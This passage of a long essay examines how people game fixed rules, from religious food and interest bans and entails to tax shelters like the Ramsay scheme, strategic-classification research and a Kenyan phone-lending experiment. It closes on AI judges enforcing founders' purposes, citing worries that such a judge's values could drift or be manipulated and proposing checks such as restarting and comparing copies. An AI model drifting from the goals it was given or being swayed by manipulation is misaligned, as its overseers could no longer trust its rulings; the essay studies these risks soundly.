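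Food bans have gaps when people can dispute which foods they cover, and there is more room to dispute what counts as "meat" than what counts as "pig". In Venezuela, many Catholics eat capybara during Lent because the Church there has long counted this large rodent, which spends much of its time in water, as fish.

Pork is also easy to give up. People who can eat beef or chicken lose little, whereas a merchant who can't borrow may lose his business. Both religions make an exception for someone who would otherwise starve, which removes the case in which obeying would be hardest. If the ban's purpose is to have believers show obedience to God or mark themselves off from their neighbours, abstaining achieves it directly, so a Muslim who eats beef sausages instead has not defeated that purpose. The ban resembles the rule about which side of the road to drive on in this respect.

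Many Jews and some Muslims eat pork despite the ban, openly or in secret, but they don't claim to have complied. Pork may also be an unrepresentative example, since people have forgotten many of the food taboos that didn't survive.

### Emptied or kept alive

One way to read this history is that people left the wording of the rules intact but made their intended results optional. In 1300 a father could bind his land to his descendants for as long as the family lasted, but by 1500 any holder with a good lawyer could undo the restriction. The triple contract similarly let investors avoid the Church's requirement that they bear risk.

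The other reading is that the rules survived only because of the devices. A rule that nobody may change can become unbearable as circumstances change, and people who can't amend it may abandon the religion or overthrow the government that upholds it. A device makes the rule easy enough to obey that they stay. Szonyi's account of Ming military households supports this reading. When tax collectors threatened the Ye family over its exemption, the family looked for a long-lost relative who was serving on the northern frontier. With proof that he was still a soldier, it could defend its privileges, and it gave his family silver whenever they visited. Some former military households tried to keep their privileges after the Ming fell. The Hu family used a Ming document to win a tax dispute in the middle of the eighteenth century, a hundred years after the last Ming emperor died in Beijing.

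The comparison between England and Virginia is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Virginia blocked the device and then abolished the rule, while England tolerated the device and kept the rule for another two centuries. But the revolutionaries of 1776 also thought great hereditary estates were incompatible with a republic, so they might have abolished even entails that were easy to break.

Religious bans on interest show a similar contrast. Jewish and Muslim authorities have mostly tolerated workarounds, though some still condemn them, and both bans remain in force. The papacy condemned one workaround, the triple contract, and from the 1830s Vatican officials told confessors not to trouble people who took moderate interest. Perhaps a ban without an approved workaround was harder to maintain. But the Catholic Church also had a central authority that could relax its teaching, which Judaism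 and Sunni Islam lack, and three religions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The second reading seems right about why many of these texts lasted, but a text could last without achieving its purpose. Ming families stayed attached to a system that gave them tax exemptions, yet the dynasty still had to hire other soldiers. That result might satisfy a founder who mainly wanted later generations to respect his law, but not one who wanted a cheap army.

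None of these cases can show what gaming does when enforcement stays the same, because the enforcers helped people get around the rules. Rabbis drafted the *heter iska*, and jurists wrote the books of *hiyal*. English judges accepted the crier's disappearance thousands of times without asking whether he had any land. In the terms used for the helmet law, much of this was drift alongside the gaming.

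An automatic procedure would probably have passed the double sale and the triple contract if it checked each agreement separately, and no Maliki jurist could have objected to the parties' intent. It would have accepted any able-bodied substitute the Wang family sent. The outcome of the common recovery is harder to predict. A procedure that checked only for an order of compensation would have released White's estate from the entail, but one that waited until his heirs received land of equal value would have left it entailed.

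## Designing fixed rules that are hard to game

A rulemaker who expects people to game a rule can allow for that when writing it, and may then have less need to change it later. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Economists have worked on versions of it for much longer, mostly for taxes and pay. Their combined work makes a better case for fixed rules than the history of entails or interest bans does.

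### Committing first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. The Jury wants to sort people into two groups, such as children who will do well at a school and children who won't. It publishes a rule and can't take it back. The Contestant reads the rule and may then spend money or effort to change what the Jury sees. The Jury does well if its rule sorts people by what they were like before they changed anything.

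Their example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used it to choose pupils, parents could fill their attics with unread books. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a book costs £10, and every family values a place at £500. A family will buy up to 49 books to get in, because 50 would cost as much as the place is worth to them. A threshold of 100 would therefore admit families that started with as few as 51 books.

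The school can correct for this by setting the threshold at 149. A family with 100 books will spend £490 on the 49 more it needs, but a family with 99 won't spend £500 on 50. The school now admits exactly the families it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule and many people game it.

But some families who deserve a place now have to buy books they will never read. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) discusses a measure of this called the social burden, the least effort a qualified person must make to be accepted. Here it is £490 for a family with 100 books and nothing for a family with 149. The rule also makes mistakes if families differ in wealth, since a poor family with 100 books may not have £490 to spare.

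Raising the threshold works in this example because every home falls on a single scale. Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule whenever costs have a similar form, which they call separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that such costs are unrealistic because they imply that, for any two people, at least one could imitate the other at no cost. But a family with many books and a child with low marks couldn't easily pass for one with few books and a child with high marks, or vice versa.

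Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large problems. A founder therefore can't count on finding the best permanent rule, but may still find a good one. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard one even when they had misjudged the spammers' costs and the spammers gamed it only a little.

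### Equal and unequal costs

Many rules reward people by degree instead of sorting them into two groups. Suppose a rule pays b for each unit of some feature, and that changing the feature by d units costs half of c times d squared. The person's net gain is

bd − ½cd²

Once a person has raised the feature by d units, a further unit brings in b and costs cd, so they stop when the two are equal, at d = b/c. If the rule pays £10 a unit and c is 2, people raise the feature by five units.

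If everyone has the same costs, gaming doesn't make the rule less accurate. Three people whose true levels are 10, 20 and 30 will show 15, 25 and 35, and the rule can subtract five. Each of them has still spent £25 and gained nothing, but anyone who refused to game the rule would have had five subtracted too. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) also point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that predictions stay accurate when gaming is uniform, but people may waste a lot of effort.

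When people's gaming costs differ, a fixed rule can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose Ada's true level is 20 and her c is 2, while Bo's true level is 23 and his c is 10. At £10 a unit, Ada shows 25 and Bo shows 24, so Ada ranks first. Subtracting the average shift doesn't correct the order, and no one can tell from the scores which of them gamed more. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, people's actions reveal more about how good they are at gaming and less about what they would naturally do.

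*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proposes making the reward depend less on the score. If the rule pays £5 a unit, Ada scores 22.5 and Bo scores 23.5, which puts them back in the right order. But the rule now pays only half as much for real differences.

Frankel and Kartik give an example of how much weight to put on a test score that people can game. Before anyone games the test, a one-point difference in score might predict a one-point difference in what the designer cares about, so a designer who doesn't expect gaming gives the score a weight of 1. People respond, the designer re-estimates the weight, and people respond again. This may eventually settle at a weight of, say, 0.7, which matches what the data then show. But the designer would do better to commit to 0.6. People then game the test less, so their scores become more informative, and the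 gain from better information is larger than the loss from underusing it.

Once the weight is 0.6, however, the new data seem to justify a weight of about 0.75. A legislature that could amend the rule would be tempted to raise the weight, which would bring the gaming back, so being unable to amend the rule is an advantage here. Banks face similar pressure from competitors, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores does worse than rivals that use them fully.

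Higher stakes can muddle scores and still make them more useful. *Stakes and Signals* examines a Brazilian test that similar students took either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, probably because rich students prepared more. But the high-stakes scores were better at predicting students' results at university, possibly because whatever helps a student prepare for an exam also helps at university. In this case, higher stakes made the scores less fair but more accurate.

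### An experiment in Nairobi

The most direct evidence that such designs work on real people comes from Kenya, where many people borrow through apps that decide how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test whether a formula could withstand this kind of attention. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid weekly rewards instead. The experiment had four parts:

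1. In some weeks the app paid everyone the same amount whatever they did, which showed how people normally used their phones.
2. In other weeks it paid each person for changing one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The size of the response showed how costly that behaviour was to manipulate.
3. The economists then wrote formulas that guessed people's characteristics, such as income or intelligence, from their phone use. The standard formulas used whatever had predicted best in normal weeks. The robust ones also allowed for manipulation costs and for differences in people's ability to game.
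4. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people if it guessed that they were, for instance, high earners. Some people saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for working out their reward.

Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. Paying people one more cent per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, though that estimate is imprecise. Paying them one more cent for each person they called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

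These differences changed the formulas. The standard formula for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts, because high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust formula kept most of the reward for calls but cut the penalty on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters.

The economists measured error by how far each payment was from what the person should have received. Across all the characteristics, the results were:

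| Formula | Typical error | Increase over the secret standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, secret | $3.78 | – |
| Standard, disclosed | $4.64 | 23% |
| Robust, disclosed | $4.13 | 9% |

The 2020 version of the study, which covered fewer characteristics, put the last figure at 8%. In both versions, a formula designed to withstand gaming removed more than half of the loss caused by openness.

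In the economists' simulations, re-estimating an ordinary formula after each round of gaming did no better than using the robust one. With the Kenyan data, the re-estimated formula came close to the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse. In another simulation, with numbers chosen to make gaming matter a lot, it swung between bad versions and never settled.

The Kenyan result is encouraging but modest. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. For income alone, the robust formula's advantage could easily have been due to chance. The experiment lasted only months and gave people a new challenge each week, so nobody had years to study one formula or a reason to sell advice about it. To imitate what people might discover later, the economists held focus groups to find the best tricks and talked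 with each participant about ways to change their behaviour. A founder could do the same before fixing a rule.

### Land

Another approach is to base the rule on something people can't change. Land is the usual example, because its owner can't move it to a tax haven or make less of it. Buildings are easier to alter. When England taxed houses by their number of windows, from 1696 to 1851, owners bricked windows up to pay less. A tax on the value of the land alone would have given them no reason to do this.

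But an automatic procedure would need a formula for what the land would be worth without its buildings. A flat charge per hectare avoids this problem, but it charges as much for a hectare of moor as for a hectare of city centre. Freezing the values at adoption doesn't work well for long either. Western Germany was still using property values from 1964 when the Constitutional Court struck the system down in 2018 because owners of similar properties were paying very different amounts.

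A land tax is also hard to game partly because it doesn't depend on the owner's income, so a pensioner in an old family house may owe more than a banker who rents. If legislators add relief for poor owners, they make the tax fairer but give rich owners a reason to put their land in a poor relative's name.

### Reports from someone else

Governments that tax income can make it harder to misreport by having someone other than the taxpayer report it too. Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested this in Denmark with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits found that people had hidden about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks or other third parties also reported, and roughly 40% of the income that only they reported. The next year, letters threatening an audit led people to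 declare more self-reported income but had no effect on the income that third parties also reported.

This is strong evidence about evasion, which third-party reporting makes difficult because two accounts have to match, but much weaker evidence about gaming, in which both accounts can be true. The financial firms that paid bonuses in fine wine could have reported every bottle accurately and still owed no national insurance. The firms also saved money this way. A third party is therefore most useful when it gains nothing from the arrangement it reports. The Danish researchers found that higher tax rates increased evasion only a little compared with lawful responses, including avoidance.

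Third-party reporting reduces privacy, since employers and banks have to tell the government about their employees and customers. It also treats people unequally, because an employee can hide almost no income, while a self-employed builder may be paid in cash that nobody else reports.

### Slopes instead of thresholds

A threshold gives people near it a strong reason to cross it. In the earlier lease example, cutting the payments from $90 million to $89 million kept the airline's whole debt off its balance sheet. If the standard had required the airline to record the value of the payments as debt whatever the amount, the same change would have reduced the recorded debt by only $1 million.

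Replacing a cutoff with a sloped payment can greatly reduce what people spend on gaming. Suppose people's true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and raising a score by d points costs £d². If a rule pays £100 to everyone who scores at least 50, people who start up to 10 points below the cutoff will pay to reach it. They make up about a tenth of the population and spend £33 each on average. If the rule instead pays £1 a point, everyone games it, but each person adds only half a point and spends 25p, so total spending falls by more than 90%. Because everyone's score rises by the same half point, the rule can subtract it.

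The slope makes some mistakes that the threshold would not. If the purpose is to support only people with a score above 50, the slope pays £49 to someone who should get nothing and £51 to someone who should get £100. Some decisions also have to be all or nothing. A person either has a driving licence or doesn't, and partly enforcing a ban on a poison would defeat its purpose.

### Lotteries and secrets

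Instead of admitting everyone with at least 149 books, the school could hold a lottery in which the chance of a place rises gradually with the number of books. Ten more books would then improve a family's chances only slightly. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* studies rules of this kind, which accept people with some probability. Frankel and Kartik summarise this line of work as showing that random allocation can improve accuracy and also reduce what people spend on gaming. The drawback is that two identical families may get different answers.

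What a rule tests can also be picked at random. The economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse workers who have two tasks and know better than their employer which is easier. Suppose an employer wants a cleaner to do the floors and the windows but has time to inspect only one. If the cleaner knows it will be the windows, the floors stay dirty. If the employer tosses a coin after the work is done, a cautious cleaner will do both. But a cleaner who doesn't mind risk may still do only the easier job and hope it is the one inspected. A cautious cleaner may also want higher pay for accepting the uncertainty.

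A permanent rule can include a random draw and still be fixed, as long as nobody can predict or influence the result. Keeping the rule secret is much less promising. In Kenya, secrecy worked well for a week at a time, and people who saw only the offer often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. The man with the 30 SIM cards succeeded that way, and a permanent rule would give people like him unlimited time. Secrecy also prevents honest people from checking whether the rule was applied to them correctly.

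### When gaming gets cheaper

The main objection to designing a rule this way is that the cost of gaming it can change. The school's threshold of 149 books was right only because a book cost £10. If the price falls to £5, a family can buy 99 books for £495, so the school admits families that started with 50. If the price rises to £20, a family can afford only 24, so the school turns away families that started with 100 to 124. An ordinary school would move the threshold, but one with a permanent rule can't.

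Frankel and Kartik's model shows how serious this can be. Suppose that people's gaming ability is unrelated to what the designer cares about. If β is the weight on the score, the expected squared error, as a share of the error from ignoring the score altogether, is

(1 − β)² + kβ⁴

The first part comes from underusing real differences between people, and the second comes from differences in gaming. Setting k to about 0.87 reproduces their example, in which repeated re-estimation leads to a weight of 0.7. The value of k is proportional to the square of how easy gaming is, so it quadruples when gaming becomes twice as easy.

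| Weight on the score | Error at adoption | Error if gaming becomes twice as easy | Error if it becomes three times as easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 93% | 198% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 61% | 118% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 45% | 56% |

The weight of 0.6 is nearly the best choice when the rule is adopted, but once gaming is three times as easy, it does worse than ignoring the score and treating everyone the same. A weight of 0.4 is noticeably less accurate at first but still does some good after the change. These figures also overstate how well the fixed rule would do, because they assume it can keep subtracting the right average shift. In practice, it would keep subtracting the amount that was right when its founder wrote it.

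A founder should therefore choose a flatter rule than would be best at today's costs, and accept worse decisions at the beginning. How much flatter depends on how technology will change, which nobody can forecast with confidence. Even current costs are hard to guess. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers with doctorates, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

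Small mistakes in estimating the costs of gaming may not matter much. The 2020 version of the Kenyan study simulates a formula whose designer believed that gaming cost twice as much as it did and ignored links between behaviours. Its squared error was more than five times that of a formula built on the true costs, but less than 1% of that of an ordinary formula that made no allowance for gaming. If manipulation costs halved after a founder had fixed a rule, the founder would be in roughly the same position as that designer.

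The rule itself can also change the cost of gaming it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test tutoring fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college's test requirements in one year therefore affect what it costs applicants to game each part of the application the next year.

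Alhanouti and colleagues propose that a college choosing an admissions rule should consider how the rule will affect applicants' later costs of gaming. In their model, the college chooses one rule while that effect is still uncertain, and a second once it can see the new costs. In simulations using admissions data, the first rule was somewhat less accurate than one chosen without regard to later costs, but total errors over the two stages were lower. Part of the improvement came from steering costs so that applicants gamed less.

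A founder who sets a permanent rule can use only the first half of this method. The founder can avoid rewarding features that a tutoring industry could easily learn to produce, but can't choose different features after the industry appears.

The founder could try to get round this by writing the adjustment into the rule. For example, a procedure could repeat the Kenyan experiment every year and calculate new weights from the results without anyone's approval. But people would then have a reason to game the experiment. If they ignored the small rewards for sending texts, the procedure would classify texts as hard to manipulate and give them more weight the following year. No individual would gain much from holding back, but an organised group might.

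The other designs depend to different degrees on how hard gaming is. Slopes and lotteries reduce the reward for gaming without requiring an exact estimate of its difficulty, though people on a slope will still do more of it as it gets easier. Third-party reporting covers less as people move from jobs with employers to work that only they can report. The simplest blockchain contracts avoid the problem because they test for almost exactly what they are meant to achieve, but few purposes can be tested so directly. Land is as hard to move as it was in 1696, but a founder who taxed only land then would have missed nearly all the wealth that people have since put into factories, shares and patents.

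## Fixing the purpose and leaving the application open

The obvious reply to the argument against fixed rules is to fix only the purpose. Instead of taxing land, a founder in 1696 could have declared that people must pay in proportion to their wealth, and left later enforcers to work out what counted as wealth. Studying the wording wouldn't help people avoid the tax, because enforcers would judge each new workaround by what the founder wanted to achieve.

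Lawyers call a norm of this kind a standard. "Drive no faster than 70 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

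Suppose a rule about storing chemicals costs £500,000 to write and a standard costs £50,000. Working out what the law requires costs £100 per case under the rule and £1,000 under the standard. After 500 cases the rule is cheaper overall, and a permanent law will usually face far more cases than that. But computers may be making standards cheaper to apply. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction make standards less uncertain, which reduces their main disadvantage. If applying the standard cost only £110 per case, the rule would not become cheaper overall until after 45,000 cases.

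Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is. This is true of people who want to comply, but people who want to game the law can use the same information to find out exactly what it allows.

### Standards in tax law

The tax scholar David Weisbach used this problem to argue for standards in tax law. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that lawmakers shouldn't put much effort into writing rules for rare transactions, because few people will need the answer. Weisbach objected that a rare transaction will become common if a rule taxes it too lightly.

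For example, a simple rule might charge the right tax on 990 of every 1,000 deals and undercharge the other ten by £10,000 each. That loses £100,000, which could be less than a more complicated rule would cost. But once advisers notice, they will convert ordinary deals into the undertaxed kind, and 200 conversions would lose another £2 million. Weisbach therefore favours simple rules backed by a standard that forbids people to abuse them. The simple rule can still undertax people who make such deals by accident, as long as the standard stops others from doing so on purpose.

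Many countries have adopted a standard of this type, called a general anti-avoidance rule. Canada's asks three questions:

1. Did the arrangement reduce somebody's tax?
2. Was saving tax one of the main reasons for it?
3. Does it defeat the purpose of the tax provisions it relies on?

If the answer to all three is yes, the authorities can take away the tax saving. Plenty of ordinary planning is meant to save tax, so difficult cases usually depend on whether the arrangement defeats the purpose of the law. Under Britain's version, from 2013, the test is whether anyone could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. In 2017 its advisory panel decided that a scheme rewarding employees with gold bullion, similar to the bonuses in fine wine, was not reasonable.

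British judges had developed a similar power long before that. In the *Ramsay* case of 1981, a farming company had made a taxable gain on a farm and bought a scheme to produce a matching loss. Without the side steps, the scheme worked like this:

1. Ramsay bought shares in a company and lent that company two equal sums, both at 11% interest.
2. It then used an option to change the interest on one loan to 22% and on the other to zero. The 22% loan became worth much more than Ramsay had lent, and the company that had to pay the interest became worth much less.
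3. Ramsay sold the 22% loan at a gain of about £173,000, which it said was free of tax because the loan was a simple debt.
4. It sold the shares at a loss of about £176,000 and set this loss against its gain on the farm.

Ramsay's scheme required two liquidations and several companies controlled by its promoters. Each step really happened, so a procedure that checked them one at a time would probably have allowed the loss. The House of Lords looked at the steps together, saw that the gain and the loss cancelled out, and refused to let Ramsay use the loss.

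*Ramsay* was an easy case because the scheme had no point apart from tax. Choi (2023), in *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, argues that purpose doesn't in general separate tax shelters from ordinary planning. Shelters claim benefits that go beyond a provision's purpose and don't fit the general principles of tax law, but so do some strategies that almost everyone accepts. For instance, wealthy Americans whose shares have risen in value often keep them until they die, because their heirs then owe no income tax on the gain.

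Choi concludes that judges need something besides purpose, either open policy judgments or fixed rules of interpretation. This is a serious problem for a founder who fixes only the purpose. If the enforcer makes policy judgments, the founder has handed over part of the power to make the rule. If the founder adds rules of interpretation, people can study those rules instead.

American judges also disagree about how far to look beyond a law's wording. According to *Textualism Without Tax Shelters* (Nielsen, 2021), textualist judges have increasingly limited the doctrines used against abusive tax schemes, because they think taxpayers should be able to rely on the law as written. A standard can therefore lose its effect when judges with a different philosophy replace the old ones.

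### Finance officers and loose standards

Experiments with accountants suggest that looser wording makes people more careful, at least at first. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) describes two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease under either a precise standard or a less precise one. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to report the lease in a way that flattered the company. They also agreed with each other more, which is surprising because the usual complaint about standards is that everyone reads them differently.

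A strong audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts, made the officers under the precise standard less aggressive. This suggests that supervision can partly make up for a rule that is easy to game.

Kang and Lin (2011) gave a similar choice to 96 senior accounting students and also found that those with a motive to report aggressively did so more often under precise rules. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2019) notes that some accounting scholars had expected precise rules to reduce aggressive reporting, because they leave managers less room for judgment. Managers instead tended to use the rules as guides for structuring deals.

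The effect may depend on who checks the accounts. In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) varied both the standard and the type of auditor in an experiment with experienced financial managers. They concluded that looser standards would help mainly if auditors also learned to think in terms of principles.

Each of these experiments captured a single decision. The participants had no advisers who had spent ten years collecting examples of what the authorities would accept, and a standard may be strongest when nobody has experience with it.

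### How standards harden

McBarnet found that British and Australian standards tended to turn into rules, which people could then game, partly because people asked for guidance on how to apply the standards. After the trouble with orphan subsidiaries and similar devices, Britain's Accounting Standards Board wrote FRS5, which required companies to report the substance of their transactions and not just their legal form. The standard took nine years and four drafts because critics complained that the principle was too vague. The board answered requests for guidance with detailed examples, and some accountants started to treat the examples as new rules.

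Advisers also used court judgments to design new schemes. After *Ramsay*, they studied the judges' reasoning to find which features had counted against the scheme. The judges had said that it had no business purpose, so advisers gave later schemes one and recorded it through what one of McBarnet's interviewees called "careful minuting". The judges had also remarked on the scheme's speed and predetermined ending, so advisers spread the steps over a longer period and added gaps and contingencies.

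This doesn't always work, because judges can react too. In 2004 the House of Lords considered a scheme used by the insurer Scottish Provident. The parties had deliberately included a real chance that the steps would not go as planned, but the judges ignored it because it had no commercial purpose. Judges with discretion can refuse to let an earlier explanation become a rule, although the courts took more than twenty years after *Ramsay* to settle how to treat this trick.

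Regulators were also reluctant to use their broad powers. Britain's tax authority negotiated with professional bodies over when it would apply the *Ramsay* approach, and its inspectors needed permission from head office to use it. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which enforced the accounting standards, could override literal compliance whenever accounts failed to give a "true and fair view". By 2001 it had never used this power against creative compliance, and it had used FRS5 only once, against a small company. One accounting regulator told McBarnet and her colleague that "a daft judge can kill a standard", and the panel worried that its powers were too blunt and might not survive a challenge in court.

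Keeping a power unused can be a sensible strategy. McBarnet compares it to the Wizard of Oz, who controlled people through an impressive image that hid an ordinary man. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. People learn that enforcement is weak when the authorities ignore a clear breach of a rule. But if the authorities ignore a possible breach of a standard, people can't tell whether enforcement is weak or the authorities thought the conduct was lawful, so some will go on complying. McBarnet adds that the image fades if the authorities never use the power, and that advisers may treat silence as approval.

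A broad definition can fail even when the regulator does nothing to weaken it. Parliament replaced the old definition of a subsidiary with one covering any company in which the parent had a participating interest and over which it actually exercised control. Companies responded by forming deadlocked joint ventures, in which two firms each took half of a new company and claimed that neither controlled it, so its debts appeared in neither firm's accounts.

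Some causes of hardening depend on having a human or political enforcer, while others would affect almost anyone who has to apply a standard.

| Cause of hardening | Would it affect an automatic judge? |
|---|---|
| Professional bodies negotiate limits on a power | No, unless somebody can change the judge's instructions |
| Officials fear losing in court or having to pay compensation | No, if no court can overrule the judge |
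| Officials save a power for important cases | No, since the judge decides every case |
| People ask for guidance before acting | Yes, if the judge answers |
| Advisers study the reasons for past decisions | Yes, if the judge publishes them |
| People copy arrangements that have passed | Yes, if the judge treats like cases alike |

Withholding reasons doesn't remove the problem as long as decisions are consistent. Suppose an automatic judge decides whether leases are really purchases and, other things being equal, counts a lease as a purchase once it covers 83% of the asset's life. An airline that could submit hypothetical leases would need seven answers to find that threshold to within one percentage point, by halving the range each time.

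But knowing where the line is helps the airline defeat the purpose only if the line is in the wrong place. If leases below 83% really are rentals, an airline that stays below that line has done nothing wrong. A judge can also look at everything else in the lease, such as who bears the loss if the plane becomes worthless. The airline would then have to find a combination of terms that satisfies the judge but still amounts to a purchase, which is much harder than cutting the payments from 90% of the plane's value to 89%. So although a consistent standard tends to harden into rules, a good judge can make those rules fit the purpose much better than a founder could have in advance.

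The US Supreme Court also sometimes forbids lower courts to turn one of its standards into a set of rules. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, calls this a rule against "rulification" and thinks the Court should use it sparingly. Such a rule can help the law fit individual cases, but it also makes judges' reasoning less transparent and makes the law look more uniform than it is, because judges in different courts recite the same standard while privately applying different tests. An automatic judge that never explained itself or followed its own precedents would give advisers less to exploit, but nobody could tell whether it was still pursuing the founder's purpose.

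### Machines that apply a purpose

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) predicts that technology will free lawmakers from having to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a very large number of simple commands for particular situations, called micro-directives. For example, a driver's dashboard might show a speed limit of 43 miles an hour, calculated from the weather, traffic and road conditions. This would give drivers the certainty of a rule while letting lawmakers keep the flexibility of a standard.

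Advisers could do little to exploit a command that applies only to the next half mile, but they could still study the system that produces the commands. If the system let experienced drivers go faster, for example, some people would register their cars in a grandparent's name.

The goal itself would cause more trouble. To calculate a speed limit, a machine needs a figure for how much extra travelling time is worth one fewer death, and a founder who fixed that figure would have written another test. A goal exact enough to calculate is still only a proxy for what the founder wanted. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* urges lawmakers to be cautious about turning legal obligations into software. If they drafted tax law as code, nobody would have to interpret it before it was applied, and interpretation is when a judge can ask what the law is for.

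Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could fix its purpose and leave the application open. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The institution could store its founding goals in a mind that understands them, not in a formula. People today can't work out what the Bible's writers would have thought of a new technology, because the writers recorded too little of their thinking. An AI system, by contrast, could spend years discussing unusual cases with the founders and then judge new cases on their behalf. If it became possible to copy human brains into computers, the institution could also consult copies of the founders' minds.

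Finnveden and colleagues think that such an institution could last for millions of years. Computers can correct errors in stored data, and copies in many places would survive local disasters. The harder problem is that an AI judge has to learn about a changing world, and learning might change its values. They suggest several precautions:

- restart the judge from its original state for each important decision, and tell it only what it needs to know;
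- give several copies the same facts in a different order and compare their answers;
- have less-informed copies check the reasoning of better-informed ones; and
- avoid any argument or piece of information that repeatedly makes copies disagree.

They are less confident about these precautions than about storing the data. The plan also assumes that somebody has learned how to give AI systems the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. People who can't change the law or bribe an official may try to manipulate the AI judge instead.

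### Two enforcers and a tower

Much depends on how such a judge handles a new case. Suppose the founders of an isolated valley adopt a permanent law that no family may farm more than 50 hectares. They record its purpose, to stop any family from controlling the food supply, and answer 400 questions about how to apply the law. They decide, for instance, that rented land and land in a cousin's name count towards the limit, and that greenhouses count by the area of ground they cover. Two centuries after the founders die, a family builds a tower on one hectare and grows 60% of the valley's food in it.

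One possible enforcer, the archivist, is bound by the founders' recorded answers. It measures the ground under the tower, finds that the tower covers one hectare, and allows it. Anyone with a copy of the record can confirm that the archivist followed it. But the law no longer does what the founders wanted, although its wording hasn't changed.

The other, the interpreter, stores detailed models of the founders and uses them to predict what the founders would say about the tower. It predicts that they would object at once, because one family now has the control they meant to prevent, so it orders the family to cut its output.

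If the founders fixed a limit of 50 hectares, the interpreter amended the law by replacing a test of land with a test of output and setting aside their answer about greenhouses. If they fixed only the law's purpose, the interpreter applied the law to something new. It can also point out that the founders were thinking of ordinary greenhouses when they gave that answer.

The case is harder if the tower has also halved the price of food. The founders wanted food to be cheap, but they never had to choose between cheap food and many independent farmers. Like the lawmakers behind Hart's park rule, they may have had no view on the question. The interpreter can still get an answer from the modelled founders, but it may be a new decision rather than one the founders had already made.

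Comparing copies can help tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the interpreter consults 100 copies of the founders, telling half about the price first and the other half about the family's control first. If nearly all object in either order, the founders' aims probably settle the matter. If 70% object after hearing about control first, but only 30% after hearing about the price first, there may be no fact about what the founders would have said.

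The interpreter then needs a default for cases where the copies disagree, and people can game that too. If the default is to permit, designers will add benefits to their devices until the copies disagree. If the default is to forbid, the valley may lose many useful inventions. Finnveden and colleagues say that a cautious institution could stop technological progress to avoid questions its founders had not considered. In the valley, that would mean banning the tower, and anything else that might surprise the founders, before anyone built it.

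The people of the valley would also find it difficult to tell whether the interpreter was still faithful. They could hide 100 of the 400 recorded answers and see whether the modelled founders reproduced them. A score of 97 would be reassuring about cases the real founders had imagined, but the tower matters because they hadn't imagined it. If rival families described the tower in their own words to separate copies, agreement between the copies would be better evidence. Even so, nobody could ask the real founders whether the models were right.

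Errors could also build up. If the interpreter started each ruling from the previous one, and each had a 95% chance of being faithful, a chain of 20 rulings would have only a 36% chance of containing no mistake. Starting from the original models each time would prevent this, but similar cases might then get different answers, and families would find it harder to plan.

The clerics who approved ways around the bans on interest faced a similar difficulty. They said they were applying God's law, but critics working from the same text said the clerics were changing it.

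### Predictability

The family that built the tower could fairly complain that it had read the law, measured its land and spent a fortune before the interpreter announced a limit on output. A main principle of the rule of law is that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, and critics of standards think that standards regularly fail to allow this. Bernstein (2025) argues in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* that the US Supreme Court's broad standards give judges too much discretion and lead lower courts to inconsistent results.

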